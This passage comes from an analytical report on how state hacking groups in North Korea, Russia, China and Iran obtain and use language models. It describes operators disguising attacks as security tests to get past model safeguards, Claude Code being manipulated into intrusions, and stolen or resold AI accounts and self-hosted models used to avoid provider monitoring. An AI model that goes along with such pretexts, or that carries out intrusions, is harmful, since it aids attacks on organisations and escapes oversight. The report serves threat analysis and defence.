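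Seven of the 19 papers deal with images or video, including the detection of faces and small objects. Three forecast the weather or air pollution. Only four deal with language: one each on speech recognition, comparing texts, answering questions and improving a chatbot. The question-answering system uses a type of neural network that was standard before today's large language models. None of the titles mentions a large language model.

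윤 takes the list as evidence that North Korean researchers follow international methods and adapt them to local needs. That seems right, but the papers are only one or two pages long, too short to judge how well the methods work. 윤 also warns that military research is secret and may be at a different level.

One published exception is a 2022 battle simulation in which two North Korean scientists used reinforcement learning to train a program to fight. According to 38 North's research survey, they rewarded the program for winning, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. Developers train language-model agents by the same general method, so at least a few North Koreans understand the principle. Applying it to a large model takes far more computing power than a battle simulation does.

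The lead author, Ri Jong Hyok, may also have published papers with Chinese scientists, and may have published in 2023 on transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to a new task using a small amount of new data. The survey matched these papers to Ri by name and field, so someone else may have written them.

### From GPT-4 to the Fountain of Wisdom

Evidence of work on generative AI is more recent and comes mostly from North Korea's own publicity. In early 2025, state media showed researchers at an AI institute of Kim Il Sung University studying GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. The pictures showed interest in the technology but did not establish whether the institute could connect to GPT-4 or only had saved examples of its answers.

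South Korean intelligence experts said in mid-2024 that North Korea seemed to be exploring a generative model of its own, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. A little over two years later, North Korea presented a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which it calls a generative model in "our style". The chatbot refuses social and political questions and warns users that they are "fully responsible" for the consequences of using it, according to Morales (2026), *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*.

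INSS thinks the chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, is probably a foreign company's published model that North Korea modified, according to 박 (2026), in *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*. This is an inference, since nobody outside North Korea seems to have examined the model's files. If the chatbot is anywhere near as good as a modern small model, training it would have taken far more computing power than anyone has found in North Korea, but adapting a downloaded model could have taken only one or two gaming cards. Several foreign open-weight models handle Korean, including Alibaba's Qwen family. If the chatbot is very poor, the case for a foreign origin is weaker.

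North Korea's past practice suggests the same conclusion. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) notes that the country has often taken open-source projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and changed them very little. The phrase "our style" would fit either such an adaptation or a model built in North Korea.

A shortage of Korean text is another reason to start from a foreign model. Most North Koreans can use only a closed domestic network, and 윤 cites an estimate that fewer than 100,000 people, probably foreign residents and members of the elite, can access the global internet. 윤 considers the resulting lack of data a basic limit on the country's AI, but it is much less of a limit for someone who starts with a model already trained on the open internet.

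The same few connections would be enough to bring such a model into the country. Recorded Future's *North Korea’s Ruling Elite Are Not Isolated*, an older study of the country's internet traffic, found that leaders with internet access regularly read foreign news and used Western social media. Hackers and selected scientists can get whatever files they need, although the state isolates its population.

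The chatbot is weak evidence of what AI the hackers have. Its ban on political questions protects the government from its own citizens, and a hacking unit would have no reason to accept that restriction. A unit could download the same foreign model, or a better one, without waiting for a university to adapt it.

In March 2025 Kim Jong Un named drones and AI as the most important areas to develop. The planned science budget rose by 9% that year, more than twice as fast as total spending, but North Korea publishes only growth rates, so the amount is unknown. In October 2026 South Korea's intelligence service told members of parliament that the North had set up an organisation to oversee defence AI, according to 송 (2026), in *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*. The report came from a lawmaker's briefing after a closed session, without details that outsiders could check, and even if it is accurate,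 a new organisation would not in itself give North Korea more chips.

### Operators who live abroad

North Korea has sent people abroad to earn money online for years, which gives it access to computing that a survey of hardware inside the country would miss. An operator in a Chinese city, for example, can buy a gaming computer in a shop.

North Korea's IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, are its best-documented operators abroad. In 2022 the US government said there were thousands of these workers and that those abroad lived mainly in China and Russia, with smaller numbers in Africa and Southeast Asia. There is less evidence about hackers. In an indictment made public in 2021, the United States charged three members of the Reconnaissance General Bureau and said that North Korea had at times stationed them abroad, including in China and Russia.

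These accusations and estimates come from a hostile government and are several years old. They include people's locations but not the hardware they used. IT workers and hackers also overlap only partly. 38 North reports that most of the workers only earn income, some of which goes to colleagues embedded in hacking groups, while a smaller number have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property.

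Some of them look specifically for work in AI. 38 North describes one worker who found a recruiter in Florida, got an interview with an AI-focused organisation, and used a language model to answer the technical questions. About 20 other companies showed interest in the same worker that day, all for AI development jobs. The source is an investigator's unpublished notes, so outsiders cannot check the case or tell how typical it is.

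Besides earning a salary for North Korea, a worker in such a job could learn how a company builds and runs models. 38 North documents the interest in these jobs and argues that the skills and stolen technology can support AI work at home. It cites reports of new research units near the main technical universities, including the Reconnaissance General Bureau's Research Center 227. A worker might also be able to use the employer's chips, but a company that watched its cloud bills would probably notice a large computing job.

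North Korean operators abroad could also rent servers. In a research survey in early 2024, 38 North warned that renting Nvidia A100s and H100s remotely through cloud services could get around sanctions aimed mainly at physical goods. It recommended better checks on new customers but gave no example of a North Korean group renting such chips. The American rule on rented accelerators does little to stop customers who hide their identity.

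North Korea can easily afford an AI server. The FBI attributed the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 to North Korea, and a server with eight current accelerators costs about $400,000, less than 0.03% of that. Finding a seller and a place to keep the machine is harder, but an operator abroad can do both more easily than one in Pyongyang. The operator abroad would also have reliable electricity, which North Korea often lacks.

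This arrangement depends on the host country. The United Nations ordered its members to send most North Korean workers home by the end of 2019, and China and Russia did not fully comply. If either government stopped hosting the operators, they would lose their homes, internet connections and hardware. A host could also monitor what they do. The operators could easily take the models home, but computers in North Korea would run them more slowly.

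### What Moscow and Beijing could add

Russia promised to cooperate with North Korea on AI in Article 10 of the treaty that Putin and Kim signed in June 2024. The article also covers space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy and information technology, and encourages joint research. That October, the two countries held an information technology exhibition in North Korea, and their ministries signed an agreement on communications and digital development. Talks on AI followed in 2025. No delivery of AI chips has been made public.

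North Korea has supplied Russia with shells and troops for the war in Ukraine, and 윤 writes that Russia has begun to provide space, aviation, air-defence and drone technology in return. In 2023 Russia gave Kim five attack drones and a reconnaissance drone. Chips would be a natural next step, but that is a guess based on the two countries' exchanges so far.

Russia is short of accelerators, so it is very unlikely to build a large data centre in North Korea, but a small gift is still possible. Ten servers with 80 accelerators in total would be about 0.6% of the roughly 13,500 chips that Yandex and Sber may own, and could run a large model for several hacking units. Russia could also offer remote access to machines in Moscow, which would leave no shipment to detect.

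North Korea doesn't need a treaty to get Russia's GigaChat 4, because Sber has published it for anyone to download. Russian engineers could still save North Koreans a lot of time by teaching them to run and adapt large models. 윤 suggests that Russia might also become a channel for Chinese or Indian technology, through the AI alliance that Putin is trying to build around the BRICS countries. There is no documented case of this yet.

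China has been the more important scientific partner, with Chinese co-authors on about 70 of the 161 papers in 38 North's count, far more than any other country. North Koreans worked with several universities in north-eastern China, including Harbin Institute of Technology. Some of the Chinese partners are under American trade restrictions because of their links to China's military. The North Korean authors had partners at 45 institutions in at least 12 countries, but many of the papers with partners outside China had little or nothing to do with AI.

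A UN resolution of November 2016 banned most scientific cooperation with North Korea, but publishing a joint paper after that date does not prove a violation. One 2017 paper on controlling electric motors, with Chinese and American co-authors, acknowledged the same Chinese grants as a paper from the year before, so the work may have ended before the ban. The other detailed case, a 2019 paper, used established methods to recognise printed Chinese characters and had a co-author at the South Korean campus of an American university. Working on either paper would not have taught anyone how to build a large language model.

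The Chinese government has been cautious towards North Korea. 윤 writes that it worries about international reactions to North Korea's nuclear programme, and that the two countries marked 75 years of diplomatic relations in 2024 with little ceremony. Chinese parts still end up in North Korean phones, which suggests that small quantities of graphics cards could arrive through the same trade. Huawei's accelerators would be harder to get because Chinese companies are already waiting for them. China's most useful contribution to North Korean operators is probably the open-weight models that its companies publish for everyone, though Beijing did not plan these as aid.

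## Which models state operators have been seen using

Operators from several of the four states use American AI services despite the bans. Investigators have also caught Russian and Chinese groups using open-weight models from China. Chinese groups were relying heavily on DeepSeek by the summer of 2026. However, none of the incidents below shows that a state group ran a model on its own hardware.

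People can host an open-weight model themselves or buy online access to one hosted by its developer or another company. An investigator who finds the name of a DeepSeek model in an operator's files therefore knows which model the operator used, but often not whose computers ran it.

### A Chinese model on an American service

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, identified a phishing campaign against government bodies. The emails carried LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write some of its commands. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model that Alibaba publishes for download. The malware accessed the model through an online service run by the American site Hugging Face. The model had a small role, which MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking tools, describes as writing one-line commands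 to collect information from infected computers.

The model is in little doubt because each request the malware sends has to include the model's name. The hackers' identity is less certain. Security Affairs' *LameHug* quotes CERT-UA as linking the activity, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. MITRE lists APT28 as a user of LAMEHUG without that caveat.

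APT28 could have hosted this model itself. At four bits each, the model's 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB, or about 19 GB with working memory, so it would fit on a 24 GB gaming card. Such a card could generate up to about 62 tokens per second, which is plenty for one-line commands unless many infected computers send requests at once. Using Hugging Face meant the group didn't have to run a server, but it also meant that an American company could cut off the malware's access to the model.

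If CERT-UA is right about APT28, the group preferred a Chinese model to a Russian one. Yandex published its YandexGPT 5 Lite the same year, but it is a general model with a quarter as many parameters. One piece of malware is little evidence of what Russian hackers use for the rest of their work.

### Claude in 2025

The best-known case of a state group using an American model is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without much human involvement.

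Anthropic could see the campaign because the model ran on its own servers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the tools and computers the attackers used, which let other organisations check whether the same people have attacked them. Anthropic's disclosure lacked these, so outsiders could not easily confirm who was behind the campaign or how much of the work Claude did.

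The group probably chose Claude because it was better than the Chinese models, even though Qwen3 and DeepSeek's models were already free to download and Claude was awkward for a Chinese group to get. By AISI's measure, open-weight models lagged further behind closed models on cyber tasks in 2025 than in 2026. The campaign also left most of the work to the model, and open models have done worst on long independent tasks.

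### DeepSeek in the operators' logs

Less than a year later, Chinese groups were using Chinese models for much of their work. In August 2026, NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reported that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, had obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. A group called Grimfengxi used it to write attack code, and another, Teleboyi, used it to research a target. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model that TeamT5 could identify only as "likely" DeepSeek.

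TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. The timing is consistent with AI contributing to the increase, but it does not show how much was due to AI, or to DeepSeek in particular.

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak safeguards. He said Western models are "highly sought-after", but getting around their safeguards takes much more effort. TeamT5 had recorded no incident with Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. K3 was only weeks old at the time, so this may have changed. The expense could equally be the large server hackers would need to host K3 themselves or the price of Moonshot's online service.

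Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, found a second set of logs. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes 2,431 files that operators left in a publicly readable directory on a server in Hong Kong. The files came from an active campaign against government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. Hunt.io considers the targets, simplified Chinese notes and Hong Kong servers consistent with hackers based in China, but it names no group and does not prove a link to the state.

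The logs from June 2026 show an unusual combination of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did the reasoning and wrote scripts, and Claude Code, which carried out the steps and kept the sessions going. Claude Code is a harness that runs on the user's own computer and can connect to other companies' models, so its name in a log does not prove that the operators used Claude itself. If they sent all their requests to the DeepSeek model, Anthropic would have had little chance to notice them. The logs do not show whether the operators used DeepSeek's own service or ran the model themselves.

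Hunt.io later found a separate campaign by a Chinese-speaking operator who also relied on commercial AI models. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) lists the archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party and an Indonesian ministry among the targets. These targets would interest an intelligence service, but that is not enough to show that the operator worked for one.

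Some Chinese hackers still use American models. According to TeamT5, a group it calls Slime22 used Claude Code inside the network of a Taiwanese technology company, after presenting the work to the model as an engineer's security test. The security firm CyCraft found thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive showing that a Chinese company with about ten employees had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Some of the screenshots were as recent as February 2026. The company sold hacking software to at least four groups, one of which overlaps with Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

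That company charged between $44,500 and $74,000 for its software, so it would have to sell six to nine copies to pay for a $400,000 server. A firm of this size has good reason to use whatever online service it can access, even if the state it works for has plenty of chips.

### Artex and the British warning

In autumn 2026, much of the concern about AI-driven attacks centred on Artex, a free program that coordinates AI agents to carry out test attacks on networks. It works with any language model. A Chinese security engineer released it in August and withdrew it in October after hackers misused it, but copies still circulate.

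At least one state group has used Artex. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes an attack on the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government. Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft recognised the group by internet addresses that matched those in its other investigations, but does not name the model that Storm-0940 connected to Artex.

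DeepSeek is the most likely candidate. The FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed this to the models' balance of capabilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when users present an attack as a security test. Li gave much the same reasons three months earlier.

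But the FBI's finding covers criminals as well as states. Its alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes the Artex attacks on South Korean financial institutions as financially motivated. A later notice, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), refers to "malicious cyber actors" in general. The figures therefore cannot show how often state groups choose DeepSeek.

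A group can run Artex on its own server without hosting the model it uses. Researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet by early November 2026, but a panel can send its requests to a model hosted anywhere. Amazon found Chinese-linked groups using Artex to steal other people's credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to run the AI that searched for more credentials. This let the groups use powerful models without buying hardware or paying for accounts.

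Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in a blog post on 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. As quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that programs like Artex had reduced attackers' costs when "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The quoted passages refer only to "threat actors", without separating states from criminals. They are good evidence that open models have become useful to attackers in general, but they do not establish that any particular state has switched to them.

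Resellers give customers access to a model through accounts that are not in the customers' names, so an operator banned by an American provider might buy access from one. The operator would still be using the provider's servers and could lose access again, but another reseller might be easy to find.

In an earlier assessment of AI threats up to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to exploit AI's full potential in advanced operations, and most other groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. TeamT5's logs suggest that groups working for a highly capable state also use such models, at least for routine work.

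### Iranian groups and American chatbots

For Iran, the clearest evidence concerns Gemini and ChatGPT. In July 2026 Recorded Future compiled reports by AI companies and security firms. Google had found in February that APT42, an Iranian state group also known as Charming Kitten, was using Gemini to write and debug software, research targets and write them convincing messages. OpenAI had reported in 2024 that CyberAv3ngers used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment. Each company could identify the model with confidence because it was its own.

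Ababil of Minab calls itself an activist group but probably has ties to Iran's intelligence ministry. It reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for an attack on an American vehicle-tracking company on 11 April 2026, five days after the strike on Sharif University. Most Iranians were offline for long periods that spring, but the group evidently still had access to an American service, whether from inside Iran or elsewhere.

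In other Iranian cases, researchers could tell that AI had probably helped but did not identify the model. For example, a program by MuddyWater, another Iranian state group, had emojis in the messages in its code, where human programmers rarely put them. Google had earlier caught MuddyWater experimenting with Gemini, which makes Gemini a reasonable guess, but a Chinese model on a server in Tehran could have left the same traces. Recorded Future describes similar uncertainty about malware linked to three other groups. The known cases therefore skew towards American models partly because American providers are the ones able to identify which model the hackers used.

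### North Korea

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean IT workers had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass technical tests and do their jobs once hired. This matches 38 North's account of one such worker. Workers who live abroad can use American services much as other customers do. Their work differs from breaking into networks, so these cases do not show which models North Korea's hackers use.

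The evidence about the hackers is more speculative. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* quotes Park Min-ju, a South Korean professor, who considers it "highly likely" that North Korea uses ChatGPT under supervision to train hackers and elite IT staff. Park's reasoning is plausible, since the state wants skilled hackers but does not let ordinary people use the internet freely. However, the article cites no accounts, logs or other direct evidence.

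### What providers cannot see

Sorting the hacking incidents by where the model ran makes the gap in the evidence clearer.

| Operator | Model | Where the model ran | How investigators knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28, Russia, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Western hosting service | Malware |
| Chinese state group, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's servers | Provider's investigation |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups, 2026 | DeepSeek | Unknown | Scripts and logs |
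| Suspected Chinese operators, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Unknown | Exposed directory |
| Storm-0940, China, 2026 | Not named | Unknown | Matching internet addresses |
| APT42, Iran, 2026 | Gemini | Google's servers | Provider's report |

Self-hosted use rarely appears in providers' reports because a provider sees only what happens on its own service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's data, and adds that skilled attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. To find a self-hosted model, investigators generally need access to the operators' files, which they usually get only when someone makes a mistake. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about one DeepSeek-driven campaign, apparently by an individual and not a state, because the AI agent had exposed its own working files on the internet.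 As a hypothetical example, if operators ran half of their campaigns on American services and half on their own hardware, and investigators discovered one in five of the first kind but only one in 50 of the second, there would be ten known cases on American services for every self-hosted one. A shortage of known cases is therefore poor evidence that operators do not self-host.

### Better models or easier access

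Operators may still use American services because the alternatives are worse, in which case losing access would make their operations less effective. They may also use them simply because they are convenient. If so, operators who lost access would switch to something else, with some delay and trouble.

Chinese groups that still use Claude more likely do so for its quality than for convenience. DeepSeek is cheaper and easier for them to get, has weaker safeguards and does not expose their activity to an American company. To use Claude, a hacker in China has to disguise both location and purpose. Li's remark that Western models are highly sought-after despite their stricter safeguards also supports this explanation. A better model would have mattered most in operations like the 2025 campaign, in which Claude did most of the work.

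Stolen and resold accounts are harder to interpret. Attackers might want them because American models are better, or because a stolen account is free to use. Some of the stolen credentials may not have been for American models.

Most known Iranian uses, such as translation, research, debugging and writing messages, are less demanding, and many open-weight models can do them well enough. Recorded Future concluded that AI had sped up what Iranian hackers already did without giving them fundamentally new abilities. The security firm HarfangLab found that AI had helped the hackers in one campaign linked to Iran work quickly but had not made up for their lack of technical understanding. A slightly better model would probably not have changed that. For such groups, convenience seems the more likely reason. Davidi may be right that Iran's own platforms are worse, but Iranian hackers can also download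 Chinese models.

The LAMEHUG case also supports convenience as an explanation. APT28 did not need a frontier model and could have run Qwen on a gaming graphics card, but it used a hosting service. A group that expects to use the same malware for years might run the model on its own hardware instead.

Account closures so far show little about what operators would do without American AI. OpenAI shut down accounts linked to Charming Kitten, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and Google later found the group using Gemini. The group may have switched services or used both all along, but in either case, losing access to one provider did not force it to rely on open-weight models. A real test would require several providers to keep the same group out at once, and resellers would make that difficult.

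The Chinese cases from 2026 better show what a switch might look like. In the June campaign that Hunt.io uncovered, the operators used a Chinese model for the reasoning, where an American model should have had the greatest advantage, but kept Claude Code, a convenient American program, to carry out the steps. Cost probably encouraged this choice, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was far cheaper than Anthropic's models in AISI's tests. For hackers who attack many targets and can accept failures, the cheaper model may be the better choice even when the stronger one is available.

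Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that Iranian hackers might begin using Chinese models in Western harnesses such as Claude Code. He based this on what Chinese operators already do and did not say he had seen Iranians doing it.
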